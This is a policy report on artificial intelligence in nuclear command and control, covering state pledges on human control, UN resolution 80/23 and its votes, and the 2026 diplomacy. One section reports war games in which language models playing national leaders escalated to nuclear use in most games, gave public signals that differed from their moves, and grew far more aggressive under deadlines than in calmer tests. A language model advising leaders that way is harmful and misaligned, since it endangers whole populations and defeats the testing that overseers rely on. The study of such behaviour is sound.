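# International agreements to limit AI in nuclear weapons systems and make its use transparent

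## How AI enters nuclear forces, and why some want it limited

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France). The other four are India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. No treaty limits how any of the nine may use artificial intelligence (AI) in its nuclear forces. Some of them have promised, in separate statements, that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Campaigners, experts and some governments want a binding agreement on what AI may do in nuclear forces and what states must tell each other about it.

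Most of those jobs fall within nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects attacks, decides on nuclear use and passes orders to its forces. Shanahan (2025), a retired general who ran the Pentagon's joint AI centre, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the US Air Force alone owns over 100 separate NC3 systems, and that a much larger number of ordinary military networks feed into them.

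### The work that NC3 does

American doctrine splits the work into five functions. Other states organise theirs differently, but all of them need some version of each.

The first is monitoring, which means collecting and assessing information about forces, possible targets and events around the world, and includes early warning. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine, radars track what comes over the horizon, and software works out whether the track is real and where the object is heading. A trained image classifier could sort those signals faster than an analyst, or flag unusual activity at a missile base before a launch.

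Planning means writing and revising plans for using nuclear weapons. AI could match weapons to targets and revise the plan when a target moves.

In the doctrine, decision-making covers a leader's choice and the assessment, review and consultation around it. A language model could summarize incoming intelligence for a president or draft a list of options with estimated consequences. Helping a leader in these ways comes close to making the decision, which is why most of the debate is about this function.

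Force management means training, deployment, maintenance and supply. Software that predicts which missile part will fail next would fall under it, and is probably one of the safer uses of AI in nuclear forces.

AI could also help with force direction, the passing of orders to launch, stop or disable a weapon. It could find a working route for a message after an attack has cut the usual links. Saltini's 2023 study for the European Leadership Network, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, rates a fault in this kind of routing as far less serious than a fault in a system that advises leaders.

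AI can also influence a nuclear decision without being used in any of the five functions, and this is Shanahan's main worry. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on a conventional war. That summary could then go into an assessment, and from there into a briefing whose readers don't know that a machine wrote part of it.

### Rules, learning systems and the Dead Hand

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both automated parts of early warning, missile guidance and the logistics of launch orders. The software was rule-based, meaning that programmers specified in advance how it should respond to inputs with certain properties. Rule-based systems handle predictable inputs well and unexpected ones badly, but an engineer can trace an output back to the rule that produced it.

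In machine learning, developers supply examples instead of writing rules by hand, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Deep learning, the dominant form today, uses so many of these numbers, in so many layers, that nobody can tell why a given input led to a given output just by reading them. Large language models are deep learning systems trained on enormous quantities of text to predict the next fragment of a word. They handle a far wider range of tasks than older software, but they sometimes produce fluent false statements.

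Saltini states that the nuclear-weapon states have already put AI into NC3, while Shanahan finds no evidence that any nuclear state intends to integrate AI directly. These claims are compatible because Saltini is mostly referring to the older techniques and Shanahan to the newer ones. An agreement that just said "AI" would leave it unclear which techniques it covered.

The most famous example of older automation in nuclear forces is the Soviet Perimeter system, also known as the Dead Hand, which entered service in the mid-1980s. According to former Soviet officers, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors then checked for the light, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, while the system tested whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If there were explosions and the links were dead, launch authority passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew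 could fire command rockets, which would fly over surviving missiles and broadcast the launch order to them. Perimeter was therefore not fully automatic, because the crew had to take the last step, but the system gave them the authority to do so. A Russian missile commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but there is no public information about what technology it now uses.

### Uses on record

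There is little public evidence about newer systems, and most of it concerns what officials and experts find attractive. The table separates reported uses from interest or speculation. The entries on interest rely largely on Saltini's 2023 survey of official and expert writing, which is now three years old, and the sources seldom specify the kind of AI.

| State | Reported use | Interest or suspicion only |
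|---|---|---|
| United States | Cybersecurity of NC3; prediction of an adversary's launch, according to press reporting | Faster warning, decision support, targeting |
| Russia | Guarding of fixed and mobile sites and patrol routes; support for day-to-day decisions | Planning of retaliation, target recognition, semi-automatic transmission of launch orders |
| China | No specific nuclear use on record | Early warning, command decisions, missile guidance |
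| United Kingdom | No specific nuclear use on record | Data fusion, threat detection, support for planning |
| France | No specific nuclear use on record | Early warning, cross-checking of intelligence, protection of communications |

The American entries come from recent reporting. Scharre and Depp (2026), two analysts of military technology, judge that AI in nuclear operations has lower priority at the Pentagon than AI in planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though the cybersecurity work continues. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* is more alarming. Drawing on contracting records and commanders' statements, it reports that AI is entering the systems meant to predict a nuclear launch and to find what the US could attack to prevent one, which the military calls "left of launch". Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports that Admiral Richard Correll, who heads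 US Strategic Command, has spoken of AI integration alongside NC3 modernisation, but it does not place AI in any particular nuclear function. His predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up decision-making, under human authority. Shanahan quotes this approvingly, though it is in some tension with his finding that nobody intends to bring AI into formal nuclear decision procedures.

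Reports of how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces come from experts rather than government documents. The one official source is the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, who said in a December 2024 interview that even the AI his forces were introducing for some routine operations had not been fully studied. He also said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which leaves open the possibility of doing so later. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites the interview.

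### In, on and out of the loop

Nearly every statement on the subject describes human control in terms of a loop. Suppose a program classifies a radar track as an attack and prepares an order that puts bombers on alert. With a human in the loop, the order cannot go out until an officer authorises it. With a human on the loop, it goes out after, say, sixty seconds unless the officer cancels it. With the human out of the loop, it goes out without authorisation and the officer cannot stop it.

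Su and colleagues point out that governments have not agreed on these definitions, and some treat "human control" as covering more than one of them. The terms also leave out details such as how much time and information a person has to make a decision. An officer with forty seconds and no other source of information is still formally in the loop. Saltini warns that fast systems could reduce operators to watching, even where the procedure gives them the final say.

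### The case for limits

Advocates of limits usually begin with past false alarms. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had entered the live warning system. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip caused American displays to show false numbers of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko showed five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack, partly because he did not expect a nuclear war to start with only five missiles.

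None of these machines used machine learning, so the incidents are not direct evidence about it, but they do show that people caught the errors by comparing the warning with a separate source or with their general sense of the world. A classifier given only the 1979 exercise data would presumably have confirmed the attack, because the data described one.

The second concern is how little time there is to decide on a response. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), an essay otherwise sceptical of the debate, puts the traditional window for verifying a missile attack and weighing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes, and argues that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons cut it to under 10 minutes. Neighbouring states have less time. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, with AI-based guidance, at a Pakistani air base near the country's nuclear command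 centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues see this as a strong incentive for Pakistan to automate its response. Correll said in August 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*, that AI may let adversaries speed up targeting and cyberattacks in ways that leave less time for decisions and raise the risk of escalation.

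Another concern is the quality of AI output. If a deep learning system reports an attack, the duty officer may be unable to get a usable explanation. Training data is also scarce because nuclear crises are rare and states have never exchanged nuclear strikes. Developers must therefore rely on synthetic data, which reflects its makers' assumptions. An adversary could corrupt the data. Shanahan adds that when several models feed one another across connected systems, a small error in one can become a large one later in the chain, and that automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes it less likely that anyone will stop the error.

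Another worry is that AI could help find the other side's nuclear weapons. Deterrence rests on forces that would survive a first strike, mainly submarines and mobile launchers. If AI could reliably find them, the country that owns them would have a reason to launch early in a crisis. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that already argues for new mobile American missiles, partly because AI and better sensors might one day expose American submarines.

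### Language models as simulated leaders

The best-known recent evidence comes from war games at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

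Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then produced a public signal and an actual move, which did not have to match. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and were presented to the models as verbal descriptions without numbers. Payne also built in accidents, giving nuclear-level moves a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. Only the side that made the move knew that the change was unintended.

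At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear posturing. Threats of strategic nuclear attack appeared in 76 per cent of games. All-out strategic war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice raised a lesser GPT-5.2 strike or threat to that level. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear moves mostly failed to deter, since the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of them.

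At least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, and individual models did so in between 64 and 86 per cent of their games. AI Frontiers repeats the press's overly loose version of this result, that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 per cent of the time.

The results are weaker evidence about real crises than the headlines suggested. The rules moved territory towards whichever side had taken the more escalatory step, so the more restrained side lost territory, and they gave nuclear weapons a further advantage over conventional forces. The briefings described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. No humans played under the same rules, so there is no human baseline, although Payne cites earlier work in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. He acknowledges that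 21 games are too few for firm statistics on everything he reports and that newer models may behave differently. He also notes that nobody proposes that language models should make nuclear decisions.

The more useful finding is that GPT-5.2 behaved differently under a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully isolate their effect. Still, a ministry that tested such a model as an adviser in exercises without a deadline could have concluded that it was cautious, perhaps excessively so, and then found it much readier to recommend nuclear use in a crisis with one. This is a reason to doubt safety tests of advisory systems, regardless of who holds the launch authority.

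### The sceptics, and the case for better warning

AI Frontiers argues that the fear of machines launching nuclear weapons is a distraction, because political leaders, especially autocrats, will not give up such an important decision. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorize a launch. There is also little military demand. Militaries need AI in conventional war to find thousands of moving targets and check whether each strike worked, while nuclear plans mostly aim at large targets chosen long before. A study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found no project on nuclear decisions.

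This argument is persuasive about launch authority, but published procurement requests are unlikely to reveal a state's most secret programmes, and Perimeter shows that leaders worried about decapitation will at least arrange for a machine to hand the decision to someone else. The larger problem is that the argument barely addresses warning and advice. A president who would never delegate a launch may still order one because of a false warning. AI Frontiers agrees that AI is making nuclear war more likely, through arms racing, misperception and speed, but it would rather regulate hypersonic missiles than AI in command systems.

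Others object that strict limits would forgo safety gains. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on arms control, calls a rule of "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong. He expects AI to be hugely beneficial for early warning and detection, but wants only the president to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. There is a good argument for this view. Early warning was originally automated to give officials more time. AI could combine more sensors than any team of analysts, tell one kind of attack from another, and avoid the mistakes that tired people make at night. If AI confirmed that an alarm was false in one minute instead of six, the leader would gain five minutes.

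The reliability of AI in warning systems is hard to establish because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a hypothetical system screens 1,000 suspicious events a year and wrongly calls one in 10,000 of them an attack. Even that very low error rate would produce a false alarm about every ten years. Nobody can measure how often the system would miss an attack, because there are no real attacks to test it against. The case for using AI in warning therefore depends on the safeguards around it. In the exercises that Saltini describes, experts wanted a separate warning system that did not draw on the same AI data, and many of them fell back on the traditional systems during the simulated crisis.

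### Some arms control vocabulary

A treaty binds states under international law once they have ratified it, and it normally sets terms for leaving. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. A political pledge, or politically binding commitment, is a promise without legal force that governments can agree to more quickly and drop more easily.

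A confidence-building measure is a step, often voluntary, that reduces the risk of one state misreading another's intentions. One example is the 2014 code for unplanned encounters at sea, which China, France, Russia and the United States have joined. It sets out how naval crews should behave when they meet, but does not limit any country's fleet.

Verification means checking whether parties comply with an agreement. Inspectors may visit sites, or states may exchange data and compare it with what they observe. States do much of this observation through national technical means, which are their own satellites and other remote sensors, used without the other side's permission. The Soviet–American treaties of the 1970s relied on these means and forbade each side to interfere with the other's. Satellites that can count missile silos and bombers on a runway cannot show what software a command post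 is running.

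## What states have already promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will keep some form of control over nuclear weapons. No comparable statement from Israel or North Korea is on record. The seven states' wording differs, so some promises cover only the final decision to use a weapon, while others also cover the warning and advice that come before it. Nearly all are at most politically binding.

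The Arms Control Association's factsheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, contains most of the wording of states' promises. It describes "a broad but loose consensus" on keeping a human in the loop, with no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice.

### Joint statements from 2022 to 2024

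In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They made the promise in a working paper submitted to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, where members assess the treaty roughly every five years. Later texts copy this wording more often than any other.

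The word "informing" extends the commitment to steps that come before the decision. If software classifies a radar track as an attack and the result goes to the president, that classification is probably an action critical to informing the decision, so a person must take part in it. "Executing" extends the commitment to the orders that follow. The rest of the wording is weaker. Each government judges for itself which actions are critical, and "involvement" could mean an officer who forwards the classifier's output without looking at it. The three governments also did not say whether a person must authorise each step or only be able to interrupt it.

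The Biden administration was a little more specific in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the public account of American nuclear policy, which promised a human "in the loop" for the same actions. In 2012 the Pentagon had defined that phrase for weapons to mean that an operator must select the targets and authorise the attack on them. This definition is hard to apply to a warning system, because such a system doesn't attack anything.

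In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, Britain promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. The promise reserves the top of the chain of command for people but does not limit the use of AI below that level.

In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and invited other governments to join. The first version included a sentence on nuclear weapons that closely followed the 2022 working paper, but the version that governments endorsed from November 2023 omits it. States therefore promised nothing about nuclear weapons by joining, although the promise that the United States, Britain and France made in the earlier texts still stood.

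In September 2024, a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI produced a Blueprint for Action that repeats earlier language on human control. It describes human control and involvement as "especially crucial" for the actions that inform and execute nuclear decisions. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint, but China and Russia did not.

China made its main commitment two months later, on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the only joint American and Chinese wording on the subject, and it is much narrower than the Seoul text. It would allow an AI system to detect an attack, estimate the enemy's intentions, rank the possible responses and draft the order, as long as a leader then made the choice.

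One American promise has the force of law, though only within the United States. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. No other country can invoke the act, and a later Congress can repeal it. The requirement also applies only after the president has decided.

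### What governments have said since

Several governments restated their positions in national reports to the 2026 review conference. The Trump administration wrote that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Association treats this as a reaffirmation of existing policy, and it probably is. But the statement omits the 2022 phrase "all actions critical to", which required a human in the loop for each critical action. One person somewhere in a long chain of warning software might be enough to satisfy the 2026 wording. France referred back to the 2022 commitment.

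Russia reported that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders. Russia was describing what it says it already does, and it made no promise about particular systems. Perimeter is arguably consistent with this statement, because a bunker crew takes the last step. In an earlier comment to the UN on military AI, Russia had called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI. But it opposed writing "meaningful human control" and several related phrases into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

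China's November 2025 white paper on arms control calls for humans to "take the ultimate responsibility" and for human control over "all relevant weapons systems", to prevent unauthorised actions. The sentence does not name nuclear weapons. It would also allow a good deal of automation, since someone can be responsible for an action without approving it in advance.

India described human control over nuclear weapons in two different ways in 2026. In February its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva, that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". On 19 October, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), the member of parliament Manish Tewari addressed the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee.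 The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans, not AI* quotes him as saying that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should take "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Unlike this wording, which covers only use, the February wording could also cover alert levels and deployments.

Tewari also offered to turn two of India's pledges into multilateral legal arrangements: not to use nuclear weapons first, and not to use them against states that have none. The offer did not cover human control over AI.

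In a submission to the UN, Pakistan noted that some states had committed themselves to meaningful human control over nuclear use and called this "a principle Pakistan supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse". Taken literally, this recommends the principle to others without quite saying that it applies to Pakistan's own forces. Pakistan went further when it endorsed the Seoul blueprint.

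North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces, by contrast, provides for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers the command system. "Automatic" may refer to standing orders for officers rather than a machine, but the law came with no promise of human control.

### Resolution 80/23

Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is the UN General Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command systems. Mexico drafted it and began consultations in July 2025. Like other Assembly resolutions on disarmament, it is a non-binding recommendation.

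The resolution's preamble gives its reasons in nine paragraphs. In the first three, the Assembly affirms that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee against their use, recalls a 1978 appeal for agreements to prevent nuclear war, and calls for measures to reduce nuclear risk in the meantime. It adds that such measures are no substitute for disarmament. In the fourth, it notes how widely armed forces are adopting AI.

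The fifth sets out the central worry that AI could weaken human control, distort the information leaders receive and shorten their time to respond, especially when they are deciding whether to launch. The sixth lists technical faults, including malfunction, intrusion, biased training data and hallucinations (confident false outputs).

Switzerland supported the resolution but abstained on the sixth paragraph. According to a machine-generated transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the Swiss delegate objected that the paragraph mixed general digital risks with those specific to AI, and might wrongly imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. The first criticism is fair, because the false alarm of June 1980 came from an ordinary faulty chip, and a ban on machine learning would not have prevented it.

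The seventh and eighth paragraphs quote promises that governments had already made. The Assembly cites the Biden–Xi affirmation, urges other states to issue similar ones, and cites the broader British and French commitment. It doesn't mention that the United States had made that broader commitment too. In the ninth paragraph, the Assembly welcomes possible benefits of AI, mainly for disarmament, where AI might help with verification and transparency, but it doesn't include better early warning among those benefits.

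The four operative paragraphs contain what the Assembly wants states to do.

In the first, the Assembly "demands" that states maintain "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. This covers more than any national promise, because it applies to whole systems and not just to decisions or critical actions. For example, software that reroutes messages after an attack, in milliseconds and without supervision, might fall short of the Assembly's demand but still be compatible with the 2022 working paper. Whether it does fall short depends on the meaning of "oversight", which the resolution does not define.

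The second paragraph is the most useful model for a treaty because it calls for published policies, which outsiders could look for. The Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states that have not done so to publish policies affirming that AI in these systems will stay under human control and oversight, and that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks states to explain how they are implementing those policies.

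That request has large gaps. States would inform others "voluntarily" and "without prejudice to national security", so each could decide how much to reveal. The term "nuclear-weapon states" normally excludes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The verb "initiate" is also ambiguous, because a warning system that reports an attack starts the process that leads to a decision but does not make the decision itself.

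In the third paragraph, the Assembly calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures through existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings. It sets no deadline and creates no new forum. Mexico presented this as an advantage when it introduced the draft, telling delegates that the text had no budgetary implications and proposed no new mechanism. Switzerland thought the Assembly should have been more specific about next steps. The fourth paragraph puts the subject on the Assembly's provisional agenda for 2026.

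### How states voted, and why

The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, list the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The Central African Republic cast the ninth vote against.

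The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour, even though the Assembly had quoted four of them approvingly.

France explained the Western votes on behalf of all three governments. Its *Explanation of vote After the vote* (2025) objects that the resolution does not do enough to reflect the potential benefits of AI, and repeats the three governments' 2022 promise. The objection has some basis, since the resolution's one paragraph on benefits leaves out the argument by McGuire and others that AI could improve warning. Several non-nuclear states had the same complaint. Japan abstained because it wanted a balance between risks and opportunities. Australia voted in favour, but its delegate said that the text would have been better with more on the opportunities.

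Still, this is a weak reason for voting no. The Assembly asked states only to keep people in control of AI in nuclear systems, not to give it up, and the three governments say they already do so for every action that matters. A more convincing motive, suggested by Mennesson and Harjani (2026) in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, is that the nuclear-armed states wanted to prevent the resolution from creating expectations about how states should behave, which even a non-binding resolution can do.

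The United States also has a broader objection, which it explained when it voted against a companion resolution on military AI in general. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the US delegation warned of a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. The companion resolution passed in the full Assembly by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Britain and France neither opposed it nor abstained, so the United States is the only one of the three Western nuclear powers that opposes UN discussion of military AI as such.

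Russia gave the most detailed reasons. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), another machine-made transcript, its delegate argued that states should not consider AI in nuclear forces separately from the wider strategic balance, and that the discussion should take place mainly among the states with nuclear weapons. He called the initiative premature because governments did not yet share definitions of AI or of human control. He said any commitment made without shared definitions would be speculative and open to many interpretations.

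The resolution does lack both definitions, so a state could do almost anything and still claim to comply. But Russia's own assurance that human judgment plays a "decisive role" is just as open to interpretation. The missing definitions are also a reason to start negotiating them, which is roughly what the Assembly recommended in its third operative paragraph.

Mennesson and Harjani report that China's reasoning was close to that of the other nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan wanted the text to also cover risks from AI outside command and control. This objection has merit, since AI used to hunt for submarines can be separate from any command system. Pakistan also thought the Assembly had overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states run their command systems and how much they tell the public about them.

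India's spoken explanation of its votes dealt with other resolutions. Israel and North Korea spoke in the same debate but did not mention this one.

Egypt voted in favour, but its delegate regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition in the search for agreement and that the nuclear-weapon states had "still elected to turn their back". Mexico had softened its draft but won none of the nuclear-weapon states' votes. A weaker text may not be what they wanted. Russia objected to the forum, and the United States objects to global rules on AI in general, so better drafting would not have satisfied either.

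### The meetings of 2026

The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the obvious place to turn separate national promises into a common one, because all five nuclear-weapon states belong to the treaty. It met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, a few months after the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. El Universal's *México lamenta falta de acuerdos en Conferencia sobre armas nucleares* reports that the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the final draft to the members because he saw no prospect of agreement. It was the third review conference in a row to fail. A paragraph on Iran was still in dispute on the last day, and nothing in the report suggests that AI was the obstacle. Because the conference failed, the American, Russian and French assurances remained separate statements.

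In June, governments and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva for the three-day exchange that the Assembly had arranged in the companion resolution. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first gathering under UN auspices on military AI and its implications for international security. The meeting was informal and was held to share views, not to negotiate.

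The clearest call for a treaty came from outside government. More than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, nuclear weapons experts, religious leaders and AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, met near Rome from 14 to 16 July. On the last day, they issued the Rome Declaration, calling for a treaty "prohibiting the reckless integration of artificial intelligence" into nuclear command, control and launch systems, to preserve "meaningful human control" (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*).

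The word "reckless" makes the proposal easier to accept because it leaves room for AI that improves warning or maintenance. It also leaves open the hardest question, which is what counts as reckless, because every government will consider its own integration careful. Russia has said it does not want phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements. No government has taken on any obligation under the declaration, which Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network called a useful starting point whose value would depend on whether governments turned its principles into rules.

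The General Assembly returned to the subject in its autumn session. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement insisted on human control over military AI, while the United States said the UN was the wrong place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain". The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. Supporters of international rules are now looking to the next summit on responsible military AI, in Nairobi in April 2027.

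Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reported on 27 October that the First Committee had approved Japan's annual nuclear disarmament resolution by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions. The resolution records the failure of the May conference.

It is less clear what happened to Mexico's own item, because news reports from the session describe the debate on military AI but don't mention a vote on a successor to resolution 80/23. On 3 November, Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said his country was still leading the initiative, according to La Razón's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026). He said that humans must always take part in the decision to use weapons of mass destruction. That would add chemical and biological weapons to the 2025 demand, but it is otherwise narrower because it covers only the decision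 to use the weapons.

Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin released a joint "peace declaration" in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump and Xi also discussed AI in a separate meeting there that day.

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* quotes a declaration in which the three leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They gave no date for it and announced no arms control talks. The newspaper reports no provision on AI in nuclear forces. Putin said afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Still, the three largest nuclear powers could discuss AI as part of the promised dialogue, which would fit Russia's view that such talks should be held among states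 with nuclear weapons.

Most of what is known about Trump and Xi's agreement on AI comes from a CNBC interview with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He said that the two leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff (2026) also cites the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it "under human control".

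If Bessent's account is right, the understanding is broader than the 2024 one because it extends to conventional war. But it is much less secure, because there is no published joint text, the Xinhua passage does not refer to military decisions, and neither account mentions nuclear weapons. Bessent's wording would also permit autonomy in military actions that are not "major". A drafter looking for common ground between Washington and Beijing would do better to start from the Biden–Xi sentence, because both governments agreed on its wording.

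The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has been in force since 2021 and has 75 parties, none of them nuclear-armed. On 4 December 2026, at the end of their first review conference, the parties called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the conference. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control*, the parties warned about AI in "early warning systems" as well as in command, control and communications. Most governments' promises do not mention early warning.

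### The wording side by side

None of these texts defines human control or provides for verification. Resolution 80/23 comes closest to a reporting duty, but complying with its request to publish policies and inform other states is voluntary.

| Speaker and date | Wording on AI or human control | Legal force | Duty to report or accept checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Political pledge | None |
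| Endorsers of the Political Declaration, November 2023 | No sentence on nuclear weapons | Political pledge | None on nuclear weapons |
| Endorsers of the Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Nearly the same as the 2022 working paper | Political pledge | None |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political pledge | None |
| US Congress, act for fiscal year 2025 | "Positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions | Domestic law | None towards other states |
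| China, November 2025 | Humans take "ultimate responsibility"; weapons stay under human control | Policy statement | None |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | "Human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications | Recommendation | Voluntary publication of policies; no checks |
| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing | National report | None |
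| Russia, 2026 | Human judgment plays "a decisive role" | National report | None |
| India, February and October 2026 | Human control over nuclear decisions; later, over the decision to use | Policy statement | None |
| Pakistan, submission to the UN | Supports meaningful human control over decisions on use | Policy statement | None |
| Participants in the Rome assembly, July 2026 | A treaty against "reckless integration" | Private appeal | None |
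| Trump, Xi and Putin, November 2026 | No AI provision reported | Political pledge | None |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026, according to Bessent | No autonomy for "major military actions" | Reported understanding, no joint text | None |
| Parties to the ban treaty, December 2026 | Nuclear-armed states should ensure human control | Appeal to states outside the treaty | None |

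## Defining which systems the agreement covers

Russia called Mexico's resolution premature because governments share no definition of AI or of human control. Treaty drafters would face the same problem, whatever Russia's motive for raising it. If a state could choose definitions that exclude its own computers, the agreement would commit it to very little.

There are three obvious ways to draw the boundary. A technology test asks whether a system uses AI. A function test asks what job the system does in NC3, and an effect test asks whether its output can change a nuclear decision. The tests give different answers for six systems that negotiators would probably argue about:

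- a neural network that sorts radar tracks into missiles and everything else
- a language model that summarises intelligence for a president
- software that matches warheads to targets
- an automatic retaliation system, which would resemble Perimeter but launch without a crew
- the steering of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed Russian underwater drone that Vladimir Putin announced in 2018
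- a satellite that warns conventional forces of missile launches and sends the same data to nuclear commanders

### Drawing the line by technology

Common definitions of AI compare machines with people. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023) quotes one that covers any machine that does work otherwise requiring human intelligence, such as recognising patterns. The definition in the Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) includes physical systems as well as software, and lists perception, learning, reasoning and decision-making among the tasks. Taken literally, such definitions cover much of what NC3 computers have done since the Cold War, including the Soviet software that reported five missiles in 1983. They would cover all six systems, but also much harmless software.

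A definition limited to machine learning is more manageable and covers the radar classifier and the language model, but it leaves out an automatic retaliation system built from fixed rules, which is the most dangerous of the six. It could also leave out target planning, because mathematicians worked out good methods for assigning weapons to targets long before deep learning. A threshold based on model size would be even worse, since a network that only sorts radar tracks can be tiny compared with a commercial chatbot.

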